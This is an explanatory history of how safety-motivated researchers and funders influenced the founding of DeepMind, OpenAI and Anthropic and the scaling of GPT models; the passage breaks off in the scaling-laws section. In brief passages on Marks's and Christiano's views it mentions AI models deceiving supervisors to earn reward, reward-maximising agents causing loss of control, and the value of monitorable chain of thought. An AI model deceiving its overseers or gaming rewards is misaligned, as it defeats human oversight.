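# How people worried about AI safety have shaped what frontier AI laboratories build and release

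## What safety-motivated influence means and how it can be shown

Frontier laboratories are the companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time. Three of them, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, had founders who said early on that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. Researchers who described their work as an attempt to make AI safe also developed several of the methods behind the assistants these companies sell (Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude). They helped make language models larger, used human judgements to train models to follow instructions, and argued for withholding some models from the public. The assistants sold very well and drew many billions of dollars into the field. People still disagree about whether these researchers made the technology more dangerous, made it safer, or changed little. Part of the disagreement is about what should count as influence.

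In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) uses "AI safety" for the whole effort to prevent and reduce harm from AI systems, including rules and organisational practice. Navaie uses "AI alignment" more narrowly, for the technical problem of keeping the aims and behaviour of highly capable systems compatible with human values, even under bad conditions.

A safety-motivated actor is a person or organisation whose stated reason for working on AI is to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Stated reasons may differ from actual motives, but classifying actors by the type of work they do would be no easier, because the same experiment often serves both safety and commercial purposes. For example, a model that follows instructions better is easier to control and sell.

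### Basic terms

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, trained to predict what comes next in a passage of text. By learning to do this across an enormous amount of writing, it picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training, and people commonly use the term for them too.

Scaling means improving a model by making it larger and training it on more data with more computation. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) was mostly a much larger GPT-2 (2019). Scaling is expensive, so a researcher who argues for it inside a company is arguing about the budget as well as the science.

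Fine-tuning is further training on much less material, after the costly first round. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's outputs, and the training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer.

A paradigm is the basic method laboratories use to build their leading systems. Training large language models is one. Another, which DeepMind long favoured, is training agents by trial and error in games and simulated worlds. A change of paradigm has a wider effect than a single invention because researchers everywhere then work on the new method's problems.

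A release choice determines what access outsiders get to a model. A laboratory can publish the model's weights, the numbers set by training, for anyone to download and run. This is the only option it cannot reverse. It can keep the weights private and sell access through a product or paid interface, which is called a closed release. In a staged release, it publishes weaker versions first and watches for harm before publishing stronger ones. It can also keep the model to itself.

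### People and organisations

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, has led it throughout. According to Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), Legg had given talks before then on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across most intellectual work. Ngo himself joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, and the podcast Manifold introduces him as a former member of OpenAI's governance team.

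OpenAI began as a nonprofit in San Francisco in December 2015. Its founders included Sam Altman, an investor who became chief executive in 2019; Elon Musk, who left in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist until 2024; and John Schulman, who worked on reinforcement learning there until 2024.

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016, came to lead much of its research, and left at the end of 2020. In 2021 he and six former colleagues founded Anthropic, where he is chief executive. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, later evaluated AI models for the US government, and joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019 and later to the British government's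 AI Security Institute. Jan Leike worked at DeepMind before joining OpenAI in 2021 and Anthropic in 2024.

People's moves between laboratories make the history harder to interpret. When three laboratories adopt the same method, commercial pressure may have led each of them to it, or the same few people may have carried it from one to the next.

Some of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation funded largely by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It became active on AI risk around the time OpenAI was founded, and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025.

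### Four questions for each case

Someone can be in the room when a method appears and have had very little to do with it. To claim influence for a safety-motivated actor, one has to answer four questions:

1. Was the motive safety?
2. What did the actor do, as distinct from the actor's team or employer?
3. Did laboratories adopt it?
4. Would it have happened anyway, and if so, when?

An invented case shows what can go wrong at each step. Mara works at a laboratory called Alder. In 2017 she worries that AI systems will mislead people who cannot check the answers, so she designs a tool that makes a model attach a source to every claim and refuse to answer when it cannot find one. Alder puts the tool into a product in January 2019, and two competitors soon sell something similar.

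A 2017 memo that set out her worry before there was any product would be good evidence of her motive, and better evidence than a 2025 interview given after the tool had made her famous. She may also have had other motives, since the project was interesting and paid well.

Outsiders rarely see the details that would show what she did. She may have had the idea and four colleagues made it work, or she may only have approved their plan. Even if Alder adopted her method, it may have kept the sources, which customers liked, and dropped the refusals, which they hated. The company would then be using her method without the part that she thought made it safe.

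The last question is the counterfactual, or what would have happened if Mara had not acted. Suppose a search company with no interest in AI risk would have launched such a tool in January 2022, and nobody else was close. Mara then brought it forward by three years. Now suppose that Birch, a researcher at another laboratory who shared her worry, would have finished one in July 2019. In that case, the tool would have arrived six months later without Mara, and three years later without anyone who shared her worry.

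| Who stays out | When the tool arrives | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | January 2019 | none |
| Mara | July 2019 | six months |
| Everyone who shares her worry | January 2022 | three years |

Mara can truthfully say that someone else would have built the tool within months, and the researcher at Birch could have said the same, with Mara as the "someone else". Neither statement accounts for their combined effect. Ngo makes this complaint about the chatbots of 2022, where the likely "someone else" was usually another researcher with the same fears and the same excuse. So the fourth question has to be answered separately for the individual and the group, and the two answers can differ greatly.

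Even a firm date would not show whether the change was for the better. Having a useful tool three years earlier might attract investment and speed up the rest of AI development, but it might also show the public what AI can do while the systems are still weak.

### Hastened, steered, or little difference

Ngo argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI capabilities, and that "alignment research" came to include whatever they were doing at the time. Their stated plan had been differential progress, or advancing safety faster than capabilities. In his telling, they scaled language models, made them pleasant to use, and justified each step with a story about its effects that nobody could check. He finds some support in two books by outsiders, Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*. Hao goes further than Ngo. She considers OpenAI's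 path far from inevitable, while he thinks someone else would have built large language models as computing got cheaper.

He argues only that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power. He does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world, because he doubts that anyone, himself included, can work that out. Several readers replied that one could accept all of this and still think the world is better off, and asked how he could condemn a trade-off without weighing its benefits.

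Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight (the supervision of AI work that people cannot easily check), gave the fullest answer in the comments under Ngo's essay. He grants that many of the cases did speed up commercial use, but thinks this was almost unavoidable because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. He also argues that models as capable as today's could do far more damage than they do. They could lack a readable chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which people can monitor. They could also excel at scored tasks but be useless at open-ended ones, such as investigating another model's behaviour. Marks gives part of the credit for avoiding these outcomes to safety work, and part to the choice to build AI from language models. Ngo agrees that much has gone better than expected but attributes most of it to luck.

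An older essay, *Success without dignity*, gives one reason to like language models. Systems trained mostly on text prediction, with very little reinforcement learning, seemed likely to acquire human-like concepts and to have few opportunities to earn reward by deceiving their supervisors. That was a fair description of the models of its day. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, writes that developers now use reinforcement learning to train agents to get as much reward as they can, and counts this among the reasons to fear a loss of control. If safety-motivated people changed AI development for the better around 2020, it remains to be shown how much of that benefit is left.

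People who think the whole group made little difference usually make one of two arguments. The first is that the technology was coming regardless. One commenter on Ngo's essay argues that if every worried researcher had stayed away from 2011 onwards, Google Brain, Facebook's laboratory, Nvidia and scattered academics would still have been working on it. The commenter concedes that progress would have been slower and less focused, which supports much of the case that the group hastened AI development. The second argument is that companies would have needed models that do what customers ask, whatever anyone thought about extinction.

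Others argue that safety-motivated people lacked power inside the companies. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), a reply to Ngo, reviews the big fights at OpenAI: Musk's exit, the move to a for-profit structure, Amodei's exit, the failed attempt to fire Altman, the creation and closure of the Superalignment team (set up to work on controlling AI far more capable than people), and the plan to free the company from its nonprofit altogether. It counts only the first and last as wins for the safety side. Musk's exit is a win only if one sees his bid for control as the danger, and winning the fight over the nonprofit took sustained pressure from former employees, Nobel laureates and two state attorneys general.

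In practice, one of the two claims can be true without the other. For example, a researcher can transform a technique and then lose every argument about how to use it. That record would show little power over the company, but it would support Ngo's reading better than the claim that people worried about AI safety hardly mattered.

### Motives and memories as evidence

Motives are hard to identify, even one's own. Ngo admits that he joined OpenAI in large part because he was drawn to prestige and power. He also recalls Altman arguing, in 2022 or 2023, that quick progress would be safer because it would use up an overhang, meaning spare computing power that could otherwise enable a sudden jump in capability. Ngo believed him until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would create more computing power. An expensive decision like that is better evidence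 of a person's priorities than an essay is, though people also change their minds.

The same test can also favour people accused of seeking status. One reader pointed out that Christiano and another OpenAI researcher, Jacob Hilton, left for a small theoretical institute, which is an odd move for people who want status. Ngo replied that after a few years at a famous laboratory, people have less to gain by staying. He may be right, but the desire for prestige does not explain much if it can account for both staying and leaving.

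Recollections have already needed correcting. Mallaby names Christiano among those who favoured aggressively scaling GPT-2, but Christiano has told Ngo that he did not support it. Ngo himself wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back OpenAI's paper on scaling laws (the regular way in which models improve with size, data and computation). Readers replied that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo withdrew the claim, explaining that he had inferred Amodei's attitude from Amodei's being the paper's senior author. Amodei's view remains uncertain, because the report that he opposed publication is second-hand.

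Former employees' silence is also hard to interpret. In the discussion under his statement, Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement and had never addressed it publicly. Another reader summarised the agreement as a lifelong ban on criticising the company or interfering with its business relationships, with the signer's shares at stake. Christiano disputes the legal analysis behind that summary. Either way, we can't assume that former employees who said nothing approved of what they saw.

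Public statements from current staff have a similar problem. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who started in 2018, recalls in a comment on Ngo's essay that the company guided researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism. The commenter says the resistance came from middle management and took months of internal lobbying to shift. DeepMind's press coverage from those years therefore probably understates how worried some of its researchers were.

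Technical papers are better evidence of what people built and when than of whether it worked as a safety measure. Navaie checked ten alignment papers, four of them on RLHF, and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. This was a pilot with a single coder, and the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. It still suggests that the main source on what a safety method achieved will often be the team that invented it.

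Decisions to withhold research leave hardly any evidence. Jan Kulveit, of a research group in Prague, writes in a comment on Ngo's essay that in early 2023 his colleagues discussed giving language models space to work through problems, and software around them to help them act. They saw these as easy ways to make the models more capable, so they published nothing and got no credit. If others did the same, a history based on papers and products will overstate how eager safety-motivated people were to advance the technology. But anyone can claim to have withheld a good idea. One reader suggested posting a cryptographic hash of each withheld idea and revealing the text once someone else had published it. Another had considered this but gave up because showing that the idea was any good would have taken too much writing, and perhaps experiments as well.

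## Safety concerns in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's founding is much better documented than the other two, because its founders fell out and a lawsuit between them made their private emails public. For DeepMind and Anthropic, most of the evidence comes from interviews, public statements, and the founders' choices of investors and legal terms.

### DeepMind, 2010

Legg had worried about advanced AI for longer than almost anyone else who went on to build it. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), proposed a mathematical definition of intelligence and ended by discussing what might happen if machines became far more intelligent than people. In 2011, a year after DeepMind was founded, he said in an interview for the web forum LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind.

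DeepMind found its first big investor through people who shared its founders' fears about AI. In 2010 Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by a small nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued for years that a superhuman AI would be catastrophic unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals. Yudkowsky introduced the pair to Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who also funded the institute, and Thiel's venture fund invested. Musk also invested, as did Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had come to the subject by reading Yudkowsky. Tallinn and Musk have both said they invested partly to keep an eye on the company.

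It's hard to say who else would have funded DeepMind. It had no product, and it planned to build general intelligence, a goal most computer scientists in 2010 considered slightly embarrassing. Ordinary investors might have been willing to invest after neural networks began winning image-recognition contests in 2012, but waiting for them would have delayed DeepMind by two years.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. The founders asked for an ethics and safety board to oversee the technology and a ban on its military use. These terms are decent evidence that the founders were sincere, but weak evidence that anything changed as a result. Insisting on them weakened the founders' bargaining position somewhat, and Facebook was reportedly interested in buying the company too. Google never published the board's membership. By later accounts, the board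 met once, in 2015, at Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. By the end of that year, Musk was funding a rival, OpenAI.

Safety was also never DeepMind's only purpose. Hassabis wanted to understand intelligence and then use it to do science, and selling to Google gave him computing power that no start-up could afford. According to *What just happened?*, Hassabis held almost all the executive power by 2018, and Legg seemed somewhat sidelined. Legg had recently set up a team to work on making AGI safe and a secretive team, nicknamed the "danger team" by some employees, to work on building it. Both struggled to recruit because so few of the company's scientists took AGI seriously. Legg seems to have both feared AGI and wanted to build it because he believed it was possible and fairly near.

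### OpenAI, 2015

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he then ran. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains emails about the idea from then until OpenAI's launch in December.

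By June, Altman had a plan for a group of seven to ten people to try to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz would decide how to use it when the right use was not obvious. Researchers would get stock in Y Combinator's companies, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Altman also had a letter about regulation, but he wanted to start the laboratory before releasing it. Musk replied that he agreed with all of it.

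In November, Altman also proposed that the bylaws require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and that the researchers' contracts refer to this rule. Musk replied about the corporate structure instead. He thought that combining a nonprofit salary with Y Combinator stock made people's incentives less clear, and that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably work better.

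These emails express two fears: that people might lose control of a powerful AI, and that the wrong person might control it. Musk wrote mostly about the second. In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman, a co-founder who ran much of OpenAI day to day, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would mean one mind ruling the world. In the opening paragraphs they drafted for the launch announcement, he and Altman wrote a good deal about keeping AI's power out of the hands of a few and nothing about losing control of it. A month later Brockman sent Musk a draft answer for a magazine's fact-checker, saying that many AI agents of roughly equal ability would keep any one bad actor in check.

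The difference matters because the two fears recommend opposite things. Someone who expects to lose control of AI has a reason to want fewer laboratories, working more slowly. Someone who fears the wrong owner has a reason to start another one. At least one of Musk's correspondents saw the problem, and wrote to him in January 2016 that giving AI away might well increase the danger. (Sutskever's reply, that OpenAI could become less open later, belongs to the story of GPT-2.)

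Hao casts doubt on Altman's sincerity. In a February 2015 blog post, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Hao notes how closely his language in this period matched Musk's. Altman's private emails can't show whether he was sincere, because he was writing to Musk, whose money and endorsement he wanted. The regulation letter is weak evidence against him, because he could have published it at once if he thought the technology might kill everyone. But he may have believed that governments would listen more closely to someone with a laboratory.

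Money is a weak explanation for why the researchers joined OpenAI. OpenAI first offered the founding team $175,000 a year, according to Brockman's figures for early 2016. Wojciech Zaremba, a member of that team, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook. Others gave up less; Schulman, for example, had an offer of $250,000 from DeepMind. But OpenAI was competing for staff even before its public launch. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone huge counteroffers, and asked to raise salaries by $100,000 to $200,000. The next day, OpenAI gave everyone another $100,000 and asked them to promise to ignore other offers.

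### Who paid for OpenAI, and who would control it

The announcement promised $1 billion. Musk had asked for a number much bigger than $100 million, so that OpenAI would not sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook, and offered to cover whatever other donors did not. The nonprofit raised far less than promised. OpenAI counted less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024). Other reports put Musk's share between $38 million (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026) and about $44 million.

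In March 2017, Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI over three years. If OpenAI's count includes the whole grant, that was more than a fifth of the total. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership, in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help it pay more attention to safety. OpenAI's need for cash had little to do with Open Philanthropy's published reasons. Open Philanthropy also said that it had disagreed with how OpenAI described the risks at its launch, and that distributing AI widely might reduce the danger or increase it. On the same page, it disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, both then at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who later co-founded Anthropic.

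The grant was a deliberate attempt to buy influence for safety, as its backers said at the time. It also expressed confidence in a laboratory whose strategy they doubted, and they had close personal ties to its staff. Those ties don't make their reasons insincere, but they do mean that an outsider should not treat the grant as an independent endorsement.

According to a timeline OpenAI (2024) wrote to rebut Musk's lawsuit, the nonprofit realised in early 2017 that AGI would require billions of dollars' worth of computing. Musk and the others agreed that summer to create a for-profit company. In July, Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called it perhaps another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and outlined a path from nonprofit to for-profit and then, at an unspecified date, to a government project.

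OpenAI's founders could not agree on who would run the company. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive, and in September he registered a company for the purpose. Brockman and Sutskever objected. They shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", in the words of an email published by Tech Emails, so they thought it a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. They also questioned Altman's motives and asked why he cared so much about being chief executive. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that Musk called this "the final straw" and told them to go off on their own or carry on as a nonprofit.

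Musk's fear of AI and his desire for power were probably inseparable, even in his own mind, and the emails support this reading. Someone convinced that AI will be disastrous in the wrong hands can easily decide that he should control it himself.

 

According to OpenAI, Elon Musk said in January 2018 that the lab was certain to fail unless it merged into Tesla. He left OpenAI the following month. That December he told his co-founders that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately or should "forget it", and that humanity's future was, unfortunately, in the hands of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Three months later OpenAI created a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit, that capped what investors could earn.

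### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a commitment to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. He wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit conversion undone, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). At the Oakland trial in spring 2026, his lawyer told the jury that the two men "stole a charity". OpenAI's lawyer answered that Musk had failed to get his way and sued only after starting a competitor, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. OpenAI also denied that it had promised to stay a nonprofit.

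After three weeks of evidence and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors decided unanimously on 18 May that Musk had sued too late. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, explains that under the verdict form, they had to stop there, so they did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding.

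The case therefore established nothing in law about why anyone founded OpenAI. Its documents are useful to historians but need careful reading, because both sides picked emails that helped them. They still weaken both simple accounts. Musk probably did not think a for-profit company was a betrayal in itself, since he had registered one in 2017. Altman's early emails put safety and a nonprofit owner at the centre of the plan, whatever he privately thought of them.

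The dispute continues, though it has moved away from the founding. Musk asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he lost, so that he could appeal before the rest of the case ended. When Mondaq's commentary appeared, after mid-August 2026, the judge had not granted one and Musk had not filed an appeal. His antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending, as were OpenAI's counterclaims against him. The judge had expressed doubts about the antitrust claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI, and had appointed a mediator. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reported that a Texas judge had set a trial for 15 March 2027 in a separate antitrust case over ChatGPT's place on Apple's phones.

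### Anthropic, 2021

Anthropic's founders have published no comparable correspondence, so the main evidence for why they left OpenAI is their own later statements. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that they had left because of Microsoft's investment or because they disliked selling AI. He had himself helped to commercialise GPT-3. He said the disagreement was about how to do these things carefully and honestly, and that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when you could pursue your own with people you trusted.

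That explanation is consistent with both a safety motive and a senior researcher's ordinary wish to be in charge. Amodei's colleagues had a further reason to go with him, since they had worked together for years and knew how to build the most capable language model then in existence. *What just happened?* complains that Anthropic's staff justify their work in many different ways, sometimes as promoting alignment and at other times as beating OpenAI or China. This is a problem because almost any decision to build a stronger model will satisfy at least one of these justifications.

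For its first two years, Anthropic depended heavily on investors who also gave money to reduce the danger of AI, some of whom stood to make a great deal from it. Tallinn, who had backed DeepMind a decade earlier, led a $124 million round in May 2021. Moskovitz, who had funded Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, also invested, as did former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In April 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then among the largest donors to work on AI risk. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Google and Amazon invested later.

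Anthropic's founders made it a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This legal form protects directors who turn down a profit for that purpose, but it does much less to force them to do so, because only shareholders can sue to enforce the purpose.

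Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to supply some of that force. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. Founders who cared only about money or control would have had little reason to create it. But the trustees have less formal power than OpenAI's original board had, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without their consent. It is also easier for the trustees to replace directors than to judge a technical decision about a model.

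### Each laboratory as an answer to the last

The founders of later laboratories also cited safety. Musk started xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He presented it as a safer alternative to OpenAI and Google, arguing that an AI built to seek the truth would find humanity too interesting to destroy. He also set it up as a benefit corporation, but it had dropped that status by 2024. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised to build nothing except a safe superintelligence, and to shield the work from short-term commercial pressure.

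Several of the same people funded or founded more than one of the leading AI laboratories. Musk invested in DeepMind, then funded OpenAI because he feared DeepMind, and later funded xAI because he had lost influence over OpenAI. Tallinn backed both DeepMind and Anthropic. Amodei helped to build OpenAI's lead before he founded Anthropic to compete with it, which is why Ngo accuses him of creating the problem that Anthropic now claims to solve. The charge has some merit, but it omits that much of OpenAI's best research team left with him. Nobody has shown whether losing them slowed OpenAI more than competition from Anthropic sped it up.

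Fear of AI does not fully explain the race to build it, because other companies were competing before OpenAI existed. Google started Google Brain, its in-house laboratory for neural networks, in 2011, and Facebook opened its own in 2013. Neither was a response to the risk of extinction. When asked about Musk's warnings in 2016, Mark Zuckerberg called them "hysterical". In 2012, Sutskever and two colleagues at the University of Toronto put their tiny company up for auction. DeepMind bid for it, and the other three bidders, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese search company Baidu, had ordinary commercial reasons.

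These companies also had most of the hardware. In July 2017 OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks. Sutskever estimated that month that Google Brain had around 100,000 and that Facebook's laboratory had between 15,000 and 20,000.

But Google didn't turn that advantage into anything like ChatGPT first. Hao argues that even in Silicon Valley, companies and investors held back from spending unlimited sums on scaling until ChatGPT had shown them a market. She thinks that spending so heavily before then required OpenAI's billionaire backers, its peculiar ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. Her argument is about how companies chose to use their chips, so Sutskever's numbers don't refute it and, if anything, strengthen it.

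Mallaby's history of DeepMind dates the start of the race later than the emails suggest. He writes that a contest for supremacy had begun by the time Irving arrived from OpenAI in 2019, and that DeepMind had not noticed. Yet in December 2015 Altman had already described DeepMind as ready to "go to war" over staff. Both accounts can be right. DeepMind fought for researchers from the beginning, as it would have against any rich newcomer, but for years it gave little thought to whether OpenAI might beat it to AGI, even though Musk and Altman were already racing it.

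The answer also depends on which people one imagines removing. Without Musk, Altman might still have found the money, since other donors gave OpenAI twice as much as Musk did, but he would have had a harder time recruiting. Without any of the founders and funders who worried about AI, Google and Facebook would still have had large laboratories and the best hardware, and would still have been hiring each other's scientists. But they would probably have had no DeepMind to buy in 2014, and no rival in 2015 whose declared purpose was to build AGI before they did. Fear of AI seems to have produced most of the early competitors who said they were aiming for general intelligence, although it did not start the competition for talent and chips.

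## Scaling language models at OpenAI, 2018–2020

At the start of 2018, OpenAI was best known for an AI that played the video game Dota 2, and many of its researchers doubted that a system could become generally intelligent by learning from text alone. By the middle of 2020, it had built GPT-3, a language model about 1,500 times the size of its first. Safety concerns had little to do with the start of this work but strongly influenced the argument for making the models so much larger.

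### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

In 2017 Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, trained a neural network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. He and his colleagues found that a single unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable, although the network had been trained without labels for this. It had learned something about the meaning of text by learning to predict it. But networks of that kind processed text one step at a time, which made them slow to train on much larger datasets.

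Researchers at Google removed this obstacle in June 2017 with the transformer, a network design built for machine translation. It can process all parts of a passage at once during training, which Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, considers essential to later scaling. A year later OpenAI used the design for GPT-1, which had 117 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI trained it for a month on eight GPUs, using about 7,000 unpublished books. It then fine-tuned the model separately for each task, such as answering questions about a passage. According to *What just happened?*, GPT-1 was mainly the work of Radford and Sutskever. Their paper presented it as a way to improve language understanding.

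GPT-2 followed in February 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. Its training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and that at least a few other users had approved of. In *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao describes it as a joint effort: Radford collected the data, while Amodei and other safety researchers trained larger and larger models. GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs and produce rough summaries without separate training for either task. (OpenAI at first withheld the full version.)

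According to Hao, GPT-2 also helped OpenAI raise the money for its successor. Microsoft was considering investing in OpenAI, but Bill Gates was unconvinced. He wanted an AI that could read books, grasp scientific ideas and answer questions about them, and neither OpenAI's Dota 2 system nor its robotic hand impressed him. In April 2019 a few researchers flew to Seattle to show him a larger version of GPT-2. The demonstration persuaded him just enough for the deal to go ahead, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

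The deal included a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once to train GPT-3. At the time, researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Many of his colleagues doubted the plan would work, and some preferred to scale up gradually, which they thought would be more scientific and predictable. But Sutskever, Brockman and Altman each had a reason to agree with Amodei that didn't depend on safety. Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling transformers, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to be as ambitious as possible.

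OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. When its input included a few examples of a task, such as English words followed by their French translations, it could often continue the pattern without further training. A single model could therefore do many tasks that had each required a separate fine-tuned model.

### Why people worried about AI wanted larger models

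In 2019, Amodei told Hao his main reason for scaling language models. His team had used human feedback to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. People can easily judge a backflip, but it raises no questions about honesty or about what someone would want in an unfamiliar situation. To work on such questions, he said, OpenAI needed a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences".

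In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that Radford helped him build a prototype in mid-2017 that applied human feedback to an older type of language model, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Irving joined OpenAI at about that time, more convinced than Christiano that language was the right area in which to study AI safety, and in 2018 he started a larger team to work on it. Irving told Sebastian Mallaby that the team struggled for a while to get the models to follow instructions, and then decided to "just make the language models stronger".

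That team also did engineering useful for scaling. Christiano writes that they had to build much of their own infrastructure for working with large language models because GPT-2 was still in development. So even someone who cared only about the feedback experiments would have made such models easier to build and use.

Amodei had other reasons. He told Hao that nobody knew what AGI would look like, so OpenAI should practise on systems that posed some of the same difficulties. Hao reports that he argued inside the company that it should scale as fast as possible but not release the results immediately, because a lead would give OpenAI time to make its models safe before a less careful competitor caught up. Ngo understands that Amodei also wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over China.

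All of this depended on a forecast that scaling would keep working. Around 2018, Amodei set out that forecast in a long document, which he never released, about what he called the "big blob of compute". He argued that progress comes mostly from applying more computation and data to a task on which a network can keep improving, and that clever designs matter mainly when they remove an obstacle to using more of both. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published a similar argument in 2019 as *The Bitter Lesson*, though he was not writing about safety. If they were right, researchers could expect dangerous AI to look much like a larger version of the systems they already had.

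Christiano also took that possibility seriously but drew a different conclusion. He had argued for preparing for "prosaic AGI", meaning AGI built without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence. On this view, researchers knew roughly how companies might build such systems, so they could already work on making them safe without first building the most powerful version. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed Amodei's plan inside OpenAI for the scale-up that began with GPT-2, while Irving supported it.

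Looking back in 2023, however, Christiano was wary of holding back scaling. Like Altman, he warned of an overhang, though of unspent money rather than spare chips, and he would rather the training runs that eventually transform society cost $10 billion than $1 billion. Ngo objects that people in AI safety have used this kind of argument to speed up algorithms, investment and public understanding, each time assuming that something else would slow progress later, which can't happen if they speed up everything. One reader replied that the argument was only about how fast AI improves once it is nearly dangerous, not how soon it gets there. This is a fair clarification, but it only helps if the earlier spending doesn't also persuade companies to build far more chips.

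Amodei's argument about human feedback is much stronger for GPT-2 than for GPT-3. The failed prototype suggests that weak models were holding the work back. But Irving's team first got the method working on a language model in 2019, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Research on human feedback probably benefited from larger models after that, but it did not require 175 billion parameters and 10,000 chips. The desire for a lead better explains GPT-3's scale. But a lead gives a lab time only if competitors don't learn how to close it, and OpenAI described GPT-3 in a detailed paper and offered paid access to it a month later.

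### What the scaling laws predicted

By the time it trained GPT-3, OpenAI had better grounds for confidence than Amodei's forecast alone. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and measured how well each one predicted text it had not seen. They found that the error fell along a smooth curve as the models grew:

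L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076

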